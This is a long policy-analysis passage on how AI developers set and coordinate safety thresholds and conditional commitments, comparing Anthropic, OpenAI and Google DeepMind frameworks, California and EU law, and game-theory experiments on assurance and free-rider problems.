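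The objection is right about motives, but the three questions also yield predictions about behaviour. If lack of know-how is the obstacle, developers should adopt a tool soon after its release, whatever their rivals do. A quick repair after a private warning, like OpenAI's, also suggests a knowledge problem. If developers wait and then adopt the tool together once a few large competitors visibly have, an assurance problem is more likely, though they may only have been waiting for proof that the tool works. One can separate these explanations by looking at developers that had already tested the tool and found that it worked.

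Other signs point to free-riding. xAI turned on one of Grok's image safeguards only in countries where the law required it, which is hard to explain by ignorance. It would be equally telling if a company weakened a safeguard just after its rivals committed to keeping theirs. A company that says it is waiting for the others can be offered an agreement that takes effect only when all of them sign and that outsiders can check. If it declines, fear of acting alone was probably not its reason for waiting, unless it distrusts the checks.

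Outsiders can observe a safeguard's drawbacks more easily than a company's motives. They can estimate the computing power a filter uses, the harmless requests it refuses and the sales it loses, much as the Environmental Protection Agency estimated what the United States would gain by acting alone. A sensible company would very probably adopt a safeguard that adds 1% to costs and prevents lawsuits, even if its rivals did not. If several companies still go without it a year after a working version became public, that is evidence that lack of knowledge is not the only obstacle.

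Often the easiest test is to publish the tool and see who uses it. Developers that adopt it at once needed only the tool, so fewer remain to be persuaded. But the test is slow, and it is a bad one to rely on where a single unprotected model could do great harm before the results are in.

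## Why can one developer not set a shared risk threshold?

Even if every large developer adopted the same published test, they would still have to decide which result is too dangerous and what to do about it. In 2014 Scotland lowered its alcohol limit for drivers from 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood to 50, while England kept 80. Police in both countries could keep using the same breathalysers, but a driver with 60 milligrams was now breaking the law only in Scotland.

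Safety rules for AI each have a test, a threshold and a duty. The test measures a capability, such as how well a model can plan work with a dangerous virus. The threshold is the level of that capability considered too high without stronger safeguards. The duty is what the developer must do when a model reaches the threshold, such as add filters or delay the release. A developer that publishes a safety tool gives its rivals the test. Several developers have also published their thresholds and duties, but their rivals remain free to choose their own.

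### Three companies and one danger

Companies' policies are probably most alike on help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and was still the latest version in early November. The table compares that policy's lower threshold for such weapons with the corresponding thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

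| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | People with a basic technical background | Novices with a basic relevant background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| How much help is too much | Significant help with a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
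| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| What follows | Filters, access controls, constant attempts to break the safeguards, and security controls | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release | A safety case (a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable) before general release |

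All three leave the decision to the company that wants to sell the model. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, see each risk report but must approve it only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other developers' models already pose.

In practice the three companies acted similarly. Anthropic added its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT agent that July, although neither had established that its model was over the threshold. In August Google reported that one of its models had reached an early-warning level for the same danger. Nobody had made them agree, so published policies can bring developers closer together, at least on a danger that every company fears.

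A company can also accept a duty and then fail to carry it out. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the contractor chats lacked the filters for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic fixed the fault and found no evidence of misuse, as a news story on Webull reported, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

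### One trial and two conclusions

An example with invented numbers shows how two companies could run the same test and disagree about the result. Each recruits volunteers with a basic scientific education and asks them to plan the production of a dangerous virus. Of every 100 volunteers, 5 produce a workable plan with the tools of 2021, 12 with the best AI models of 2023, and 20 with the new model.

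Both companies have decided that a model gives significant help if it at least doubles the success rate. One compares the new model with the tools of 2021, as OpenAI's policy does, and finds that the success rate has quadrupled, so the model is above the threshold. The other compares it with the models of 2023, a baseline that Anthropic gives as an example in its separate threshold for novel weapons, and finds that the rate has risen by two thirds, which is below the threshold.

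Even with the same baseline, companies could disagree because 100 volunteers is a small sample. The difference between 12% and 20% is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 18. A company that adds safeguards only once it has proof of extra danger would add none, since the true difference could be zero. A company that adds safeguards unless it can rule out a doubling would have to add them, since the interval includes a doubling, which is a difference of 12 points.

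A company that measures expected harm, as Google's wording suggests, would also need to know how many of those 20 people could carry out their plan in a laboratory. If nearly all of them would fail to grow the virus, better plans may add little harm. Each of these companies could reach its conclusion honestly, though each might find it easier to accept a conclusion that lets it release the model.

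### How Anthropic kept rewording its thresholds

Anthropic revised two of its thresholds in the first half of 2026 and the following weeks. One concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The February version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), set this threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

Readers pointed out that the threshold could mean doubling the pace at which models improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. These are different, because a research team that works twice as fast still has to wait for computing power to run its experiments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) specified the pace of improvement. If computing power and better algorithms together normally make training 9 times as effective in a year, doubling the pace would make it 81 times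 as effective, which is two years' growth in one. The new version also added that models cross the threshold if they can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

The April wording compared progress with what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI kept it steady, it would be twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, even though it had not sped up. In July Anthropic ruled this case out by also requiring progress to be double the fastest sustained pace it had seen before AI contributed much. It also required further acceleration to seem likely, rather than just possible. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

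In May Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The old version covered models that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support. The new one covers models that can substitute for one of the few hundred specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to such weapons. Anthropic (2026) said it made the change to "better track the threat model of concern".

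Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new threshold covers only scarce expertise and leaves out other ways a model could help. That is right, but the new threshold also counts damage comparable to that of COVID-19, whereas the old one required damage far beyond it. By June, a rival that had copied the February threshold would have had a different threshold from Anthropic's, stricter in one respect and looser in another.

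Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks a company should keep to its threshold even when crossing it seems harmless, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons this case doesn't count. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but wants much better evidence before they do. Anthropic's revisions mostly look like honest repairs to unclear wording, but only Anthropic could decide whether to make them, and the July change made the research threshold harder to cross a few months before the company reached it.

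### A threshold of 2 and an estimate of 1.97

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access to the unredacted report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that one set of figures in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

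Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, read METR's wider study of Anthropic and reached a different conclusion. Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, at least by the time of the study in October. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the study's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Careful people can therefore disagree about whether the company is above or below the twofold threshold.

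On November 10 Anthropic announced, in an amended prospectus for its planned sale of shares, that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The prospectus does not identify the future models, so a rival trying to apply the same threshold would have to guess which ones Anthropic had in mind.

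It was also unclear what Anthropic had to do after meeting the threshold, and the company was still "evaluating the implications." Its policy for this case includes keeping records of all critical AI development, using AI to search them for threats, and doing ambitious security research. The policy does not include an automatic pause, although Anthropic has promised delays in some situations that depend on its competitors. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company did pause the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that safety and security could catch up.

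It would also not be enough for other companies to copy the wording, because Anthropic measures a doubling against its own past. A company whose training normally becomes 9 times as effective each year would cross the threshold at 81 times, or two normal years of progress in one. A company with a normal rate of 3 times would cross it at 9, so it would have to act at a pace that the faster company considers normal.

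### Groups that did not know where the danger began

Companies disagree about thresholds partly because nobody knows at what level of capability a catastrophe becomes likely. *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), by Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg, examines how such uncertainty affects cooperation. The paper is about climate change, but the game it uses is abstract.

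In one experiment, 400 people played for real money in groups of ten. Each player could give up to 20 chips to a common pool. Ten of these chips cost the player €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the total fell short of a threshold, everyone in the group lost €15. Before choosing, players could propose a target for the group and pledge a contribution, but they did not have to keep their word.

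Groups that knew the threshold was 150 chips usually reached it. Groups cooperated just as well when they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. Cooperation collapsed when players knew only that the threshold was somewhere from 100 to 200 chips.

The payoffs explain why. If a group has 149 chips and needs 150, a player who adds a €1 chip saves €15. Players therefore want to contribute when their group is about to succeed, but not when it will fall far short. This is an assurance problem, which the proposals and pledges help to solve.

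If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each chip added within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the player who pays for it, plus the usual €0.05, so the player spends €1 to gain €0.20. The ten players together gain €2, but each does better by holding back even if the others are certain to contribute, which makes this a free-rider problem.

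More generally, if the threshold lies somewhere in a range of *R* chips, an extra €1 chip is worth 0.05 + 15/*R* euros to the player who adds it. This is at least €1 only if *R* is about 16 or less:

| Where the threshold may lie | Value of one more €1 chip to the player | Value to the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | €15.50 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | €8.00 |
| 125 to 175 | €0.35 | €3.50 |
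| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | €2.00 |

In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg tried narrower ranges and found that behaviour did change sharply around such a dividing line. Groups often avoided the disaster when the uncertainty was small, but almost never when it was large.

Publication can therefore help even when it doesn't make safeguards cheaper. A published test that shows more exactly where a danger begins could turn a free-rider problem back into an assurance problem, but it would have to narrow the range a lot. Halving the range from 100 chips to 50 only raises the value of a chip from €0.20 to €0.35, still far below its cost.

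The experiment also suggests that AI companies would need to do more than announce a common threshold. Players who did not know where the danger lay could still propose a target and pledge to meet it, but they then gave too little. Developers could likewise agree on a threshold without knowing where the danger starts. If they privately believe that it may start well above the threshold, or may already have started, each gains little by stopping exactly at the agreed point.

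The experiment differs from AI development in other ways. The players all faced the same known odds, while AI developers disagree about the odds. In the experiment everyone's contributions added up, whereas one careless developer can undo the precautions of several others. AI may also have no sharp threshold. If the danger rises gradually with capability, as in some versions of Fudenberg and Koh's model, better measurement would not reveal a point at which one company's restraint is decisive. But the few leading AI developers know one another and make such choices repeatedly, which should make cooperation easier than among anonymous players in a laboratory. The result that probably carries over best is that uncertainty about where the danger begins harms cooperation more than uncertainty about how bad it would be.

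### Should there be a single threshold?

Some disagreement between companies about thresholds is useful. A chatbot open to anyone needs a stricter biology threshold than the same model in a laboratory with staff the developer has vetted, and Anthropic already applies different safeguards in these two cases. A model that designs proteins and a model that writes software may get the same score on a written biology test but pose different dangers.

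Committing to a threshold too early is a greater worry. In 2023 Anthropic had a threshold for models able to copy themselves and survive without human help. A year later it decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not call for its stronger safeguards, and made the threshold a "checkpoint" that would only prompt more tests. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because they might miss new dangers and its best tests kept changing. Had every developer adopted the 2023 policy by treaty, they would all have been spending money on the wrong safeguard, and they would all have had to agree before correcting it. A shared threshold that was too lax would be worse, because no stricter company would remain to show that more was possible.

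These are good reasons not to fix one capability score for every model today, but weaker reasons not to agree on what counts as evidence. Developers could agree on which baseline to use, how hard testers must try to bring out a model's abilities, how to report uncertainty, and whether a company must show that its model is safe or others must show that it is dangerous. In the virus plans example, the two companies already shared the rule about doubling, so they would have reached the same conclusion once they agreed on the baseline and the burden of proof.

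Anthropic warns in its policy that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and proposes that outside bodies decide which arguments for safety are adequate. It wants governments to harmonise their standards of evidence, and suggests that auditors or standards organisations could start doing this sooner, voluntarily.

Such a standard could catch the kind of problem METR (2026) found in May 2026 when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it found the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this" and relied partly on its own tests and on what had happened since the model's release. A company that reaches the right answer on weak evidence may reach the wrong one next time, and a rule about thresholds alone would not reveal that the evidence was weak.

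Competition, however, limits how much evidence companies will share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but a rival that wanted to apply the same standard of evidence to its own models could not see how METR and Anthropic had applied it. Common standards would therefore need an outside body that sees confidential evidence from several companies, and METR's work at one company is at best a start.

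### What the law fixes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon.

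Each of these developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, what thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous capabilities. It must follow that framework and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. The law therefore makes the framework binding but still lets the company choose the thresholds. A company could respond by writing a vaguer framework, which would be harder to violate. Anthropic keeps a separate voluntary policy that uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and it deals with California's definition in other documents.

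The European Union's AI Act goes somewhat further. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 offers developers one way to show that they comply. It names four dangers that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers for these dangers, and may go ahead with a model only if they find the risk acceptable.

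Signatories write the risk tiers themselves, so two of them can still set different thresholds for biological weapons. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and its AI Office can compare several companies' frameworks and object to the most lax. That could bring thresholds closer together over time. For now, the numerical thresholds that bind every developer in California and Europe concern computing operations, revenue and the size of a disaster, which are much easier to measure than a model's ability to help build a weapon.

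## Can developers make their safety promises depend on each other?

The safety laws in California and Europe let companies choose most of their own thresholds, so a careful developer still has to decide how much to promise when its rivals may promise less. It could make a conditional commitment, a promise to take a safety measure if rivals take it too, so that it doesn't bear the burden alone. But if every developer does this, they may all wait for each other.

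### Anthropic's two lists

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then promises. If a model became capable enough to be dangerous in a certain way, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards, and if it couldn't do so in time, it would pause. Anthropic described the safeguards for the next models in detail but left those for later models largely undefined, hoping to know more by the time it needed them.

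In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and divided it into two lists. The first covers what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping its existing filters against biological misuse and publishing regular risk reports. The second has recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks these would keep the risk of catastrophe low if every leading developer followed them, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

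The difference between the lists is largest for the most capable models. Anthropic recommends that, once AI dramatically speeds up AI research, the industry go much further than Anthropic's own plans for record-keeping and security research. Under this recommendation, each developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a team backed by a powerful state, or the developer's own chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis, that the company withdrew promises about future safeguards, including security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model's weights, but did not weaken any safeguard it already had.

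Anthropic's stated reason is a collective-action problem. The danger to the public depends on what all developers do, and if one paused while the others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer could also no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is plausible but doesn't hold for every race. In Gan's model, a lab that slowed down on its own still reduced the risk, because its rivals responded by slowing down somewhat. Anthropic is assuming that its rivals would respond differently, or that what it would lose by falling behind outweighs the reduction in risk.

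Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. Governments had meanwhile become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some safeguards that the old policy seemed to require may also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was not yet achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies.

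### Three situations in which rivals matter

The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also introduced an Appendix A, on commitments related to competitors. In the July version it covers three scenarios:

| Scenario | Trigger | Promise | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
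| Competitors with strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has caught up |
| A competitor with a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

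A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The promise about better safeguards applies to less capable models too.

A developer with a long lead can wait. In the example of North and South, a developer without a rival would use a safeguard even at costs that would deter it under competition. If Anthropic were eight months ahead, it could spend most of that time making its model safer. The promise would lapse once a competitor had nearly caught up, even if the model was not yet safe.

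The scenario in which competitors are careful resembles an assurance problem, because Anthropic promises to be careful once it is confident that the others are. However, a single careless competitor releases it from the promise, so the promise may well not apply even if each competitor, taken individually, is probably careful. The wording also doesn't specify whether Anthropic would have to match the most careful of these competitors or only the least careful.

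Anthropic would presumably want a better safeguard at comparable cost anyway, and may lack only the knowledge of how to build it. A competitor that publishes its tool does much to trigger this promise, since publication shows Anthropic how well the safeguard works and saves Anthropic the cost of developing it. Williams and Freund would like other companies to make the same promise. But the promise doesn't cover a safeguard that costs Anthropic much more than it costs the competitor, and Anthropic can keep releasing models while it tries to catch up.

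No scenario covers the case in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless, so Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case. If it justifies going ahead by pointing to the risks that other companies already impose, it must explain in its risk report how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. It must also report what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

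The end of 2026 may well fall into that uncovered case. In November Anthropic decided that it had met the research threshold, based on models it expected to build, so it may soon have a highly capable model. But Amodei describes a world in which many actors can build powerful AI, which makes it hard to show that no competitor will soon have such a model too. Jailbreak tests that summer found weak safeguards at xAI and Google, so it would be equally hard to show that every competitor is careful.

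### Promises that raise standards and exceptions that lower them

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have clauses about rivals, but theirs mainly give reasons for doing less. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company may lower the safeguards it requires of itself if it can confirm that another developer has released a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

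Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 is looser. The company writes that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. It does not explain how it would decide that others had fallen short, and it sets no minimum for its own safeguards in that case.

Anthropic used to have an exception of this kind. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. The next, broader version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised that in this case it would press the US government to act. Williams and Freund point out that the 2026 rewrite reversed this approach by starting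 from a lower standard, which Anthropic promises to raise if other developers are careful or if it is well ahead.

An invented example shows why the direction matters. Suppose that North, South and a third developer, East, have safeguards worth 8, 6 and 4 points out of 10. The table follows them under three different clauses, assuming that each developer makes full use of any permission to relax:

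| | Match the most careful | Relax to the level of the least careful | Relax, but stay one point above the least careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8, 6, 4 | 8, 6, 4 | 8, 6, 4 |
| After everyone has applied the clause | 8, 8, 8 | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 4 |
| After East cuts its safeguards by 2 points and the others respond | 8, 8, 6, and East must return to 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 2 |

If South then invented a safeguard that raised it to 9, the matching clause would require North and East to follow, but the relaxing clauses would not. OpenAI's condition that it must stay ahead of the careless developer limits the drop, as the last column shows, but OpenAI's standard could still fall as the careless developer's does.

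Mistakes also have different effects under the two clauses. Suppose all three developers are at 8 and North wrongly believes that South has dropped to 7. Under a relaxing clause, North may then drop to 7. South can respond to that real reduction by dropping to 7 too, which makes North's false belief true. Under a matching clause, a developer that overestimates a rival wastes some money on being too careful.

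Clauses that let a developer relax its safety promises can still help, because the prospect of retaliation can deter a rival from breaking its own. In the free-rider problem that North and South faced at a cost of 7, each got 1 if both were careful, 2 if it alone was fast, and 0 if both were fast. Suppose they play this game every year, and each will stop being careful for good once the other does. A developer that goes fast now gets 2 this year and 0 afterwards, while one that stays careful gets 1 every year. If each year counts for a fraction *d* of the one before, staying careful is worth 1 + *d* + *d*² + ..., or 1/(1 − *d*). This is at least 2 if *d* is at least 0.5, so two reasonably patient developers could both remain careful without outside enforcement.

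The threat depends on quick detection. If North needs two years to notice that South has gone fast, South gets 2 in both years, and *d* must be at least about 0.71 for the threat to work. The rival must also care whether North is careful. East may not, and if North relaxes to punish East, everybody else loses a protection. A clause that let a developer relax only in response to rivals that had made the same promise would avoid part of this problem, but none of the three companies has written one.

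### Who goes first?

Even developers that want simultaneous adoption may not achieve it. At a cost of 4, North and South each got 4 if both were careful and 0 if both were fast, but a developer that was careful alone got −3. If North adopts the safeguard in March and South follows in September, North is careful alone for six months, and in March it cannot be sure that South will follow at all. South can reason the same way, so they may both wait indefinitely.

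Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors does not remove this difficulty. If every developer made the same promise, each would wait for strong evidence that the others were already careful, and none would have to take more care to keep its promise.

An assurance contract is a set of pledges that take effect only when enough parties have signed. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter, for example, charges a project's backers only if the project reaches its funding goal by the deadline. The Montreal Protocol likewise came into force only once enough governments had ratified it. Two AI developers could promise to use a safeguard from 1 March, provided both sign by 1 February.

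With the contract and a cost of 4, North has nothing to lose by signing. If South signs as well, each gets 4. If South doesn't, the pledge never takes effect and North stays at 0 instead of falling to −3. Without the contract, North needed 60% confidence that South would be careful, but now it can sign no matter how unlikely it thinks South is to sign. The contract also replaces a difficult judgment about a rival's safeguards with a fact anyone can check, namely whether the rival has signed.

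An agreement that takes effect only if enough developers sign may still fail because too few bother to sign. A developer that expects too few signatures gains nothing by adding its own, and it may have to spend money on preparations. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy, the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who signed if the contract fails, so signers benefit whether or not it succeeds. A government or foundation could do something similar for AI developers by covering their preparation costs if an agreement fell through.

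Choosing how many developers must sign is harder. If five developers matter and the contract needs all five, any one of them can block it or demand a concession for signing. If it needs only four, each may hope to be the fifth, which benefits from the others' restraint without having to restrain itself. A lower number suits safeguards that are useful even when a developer stays out, such as a common format for incident reports, but works badly for weakest-link problems.

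An assurance contract also does not stop later cheating. This is less of a problem at a cost of 4, because a developer that believes its rival is keeping the agreement gets 4 by keeping it too and only 2 by breaking it. At a cost of 7, the same developer gets 1 by keeping the agreement and 2 by secretly dropping the safeguard, so everyone may sign and then cheat. The contract removes the fear of going first, but it does not change the payoffs after the starting date unless it includes a penalty. Even at a cost of 4, a developer that thinks its rival is probably cheating will drop the safeguard too, so the signatories need some proof of compliance.

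### The lowest number in the room

The economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested how hard it is to coordinate without a contract in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). In their minimum-effort game, each player secretly chose a whole number from 1 to 7, with higher numbers representing more effort. Each player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Any effort above the group's lowest number was therefore wasted.

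Each player earned $1.30 if everybody chose 7 and $0.70 if everybody chose 1. Someone who chose 7 when another player chose 1 earned only $0.10. This was purely an assurance problem, because no one could gain by choosing a lower number once the group had settled on 7. A player who dropped to 6 would save 10 cents but lose 20.

The researchers ran the game with 107 people in seven groups of 14 to 16. The players could not talk, and after each round they learned the lowest number chosen in their group. In the first round, 33 people chose 7 and only 2 chose 1, so most were willing to make an effort. But no group had a minimum above 4, and players who had chosen more than their group's minimum saw that they had wasted money. By the tenth round, 77 of the 107 chose 1, and the minimum in every group was 1.

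Large groups collapsed because each player had to trust all the others at once. If each of the others chooses either 7 or 1, then 7 is the better choice only if there is at least a 50% chance that *all* of them choose 7. With one other player, a 50% chance that they choose 7 is enough, but with 14 others acting independently, each must have about a 95% chance of choosing it. Consistent with this calculation, when the researchers put people into fixed pairs, most pairs settled on 7.

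The researchers also removed the cost of choosing a high number. Within five rounds nearly everyone in the large groups chose 7, but when the cost came back, their choices fell sharply again. A published tool would work like removing that cost if it made the safeguard free to run as well as free to obtain. More often a tool only makes the safeguard cheaper. With four developers and the original payoffs, each must have about a 79% chance of being careful for care to be worthwhile. Cutting the cost of effort from 10 cents to 5 lowers that figure to 63%, but developers would still have to trust one another a good deal.

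AI developers are in some ways better placed than these students because there are fewer of them, they can talk to each other, and they can adopt a safeguard in stages. Roberto Weber found in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006) that groups could sustain high effort by starting with two people and growing slowly, if newcomers knew the group's history. Groups that started at full size did badly. This suggests starting an agreement with two or three developers that already trust each other's safeguards and adding others later, though an early agreement without the least careful developer would protect the public less.

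The developers are worse placed than the students in other ways. The students learned the true minimum after every round, while a developer may never find out how careful its rivals are. The students also had identical payoffs, and all of them were better off at 7.

### Did Anthropic abandon a promise?

The 2026 change upset many people who had closely followed Anthropic's policy. Some recalled that employees had compared the policy to the rope that bound Ulysses to the mast, because it was meant to stop the company from giving in to temptation later. Others said that people had chosen where to work partly because of it. The critics accepted that Anthropic would adjust the details as it learned more, but they saw the promise to pause as the policy's central idea. They argued that a company has not committed itself if it can drop the commitment when it becomes inconvenient.

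Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic and had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, replied that a voluntary pause by one company had never been a main goal. He had wanted the policies to push companies to build safeguards faster and to give governments practices they could turn into law. Early descriptions of the idea had included escape clauses in case others raced ahead. He wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of an unconditional promise, and he thought people should expect the first version of a new kind of policy to change fundamentally.

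Both sides are partly right. Anthropic's old policy contained an exception in case rivals were careless, so in principle its promises had always been conditional. But the exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. People who relied on that impression had reason to feel misled.

Karnofsky also argued that the old promises had begun to do harm. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. The policy would then have called for protection against state-backed attackers, which he believed the company could not achieve in that time without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff therefore had a reason to conclude that a model was still below the threshold. He expected that they could assess the risks more honestly without such severe consequences. He credited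 the old policy with success where its goals were difficult but achievable, as with the filters against jailbreaks.

Some critics objected that a company is careful only as long as it acts carefully, so one that goes as fast as a careless rival to keep up is no longer careful. They would rather have at least one company that had to show its models were safe before going ahead, because otherwise the industry might come to see the absence of such proof as normal. Williams and Freund share some of these concerns and warn that other companies may use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adopting its risk reports. They also think a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted others to act.

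Karnofsky expected a lone pause to have the opposite effect. He thought that in the political climate of early 2026, Anthropic would look alarmist and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He compared the situation to a contest in which the leader can most credibly offer a draw. He also doubted that the industry faced a prisoner's dilemma, because he thought some companies not far behind would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If those companies would not slow down even if everyone else did, a conditional promise could not get them to slow down either. Karnofsky did not name the companies in this forecast. Critics added that Anthropic's leaders stood to make a great deal of money if the company kept growing. That is a reason to examine the leaders' forecasts closely, but it does not show that the forecasts are wrong.

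Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options: keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly. Using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer that it dropped the promise openly, but they think it could have promised more that did not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing very capable models. They also say that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. By late 2026 Amodei was publicly proposing legislation, which partly answers that criticism.

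The complaint about vague triggers is harder to answer. Anthropic decides for itself what counts as "clear" or "strong" evidence, how soon is "soon" and whether its lead is "significant". Whether a model is highly capable can also be uncertain. In November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the research threshold. Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgment. Karnofsky conceded that the appendix mostly signals the company's intentions and does not attempt a robust solution to the coordination problem. He defended the vagueness by saying that it is very hard to learn what safeguards competitors have, or even what their unreleased models can do. A rule that forced Anthropic to pause whenever it lacked proof about its rivals could commit it to a very expensive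 action that nobody thought wise.

That is a fair reason not to write a stricter rule alone. It also means competitors can't rely on the appendix. A rival deciding whether to invest in stronger safeguards would want to know that Anthropic would then have to match them, and it can't know this if Anthropic alone judges the evidence. Karnofsky hoped companies would make the evidence available. If Anthropic found a convincing way to show that its models were under control, he expected it to publish the proof or share it privately with competitors. If every company did the same, the conditional promises could begin to put pressure on all of them.

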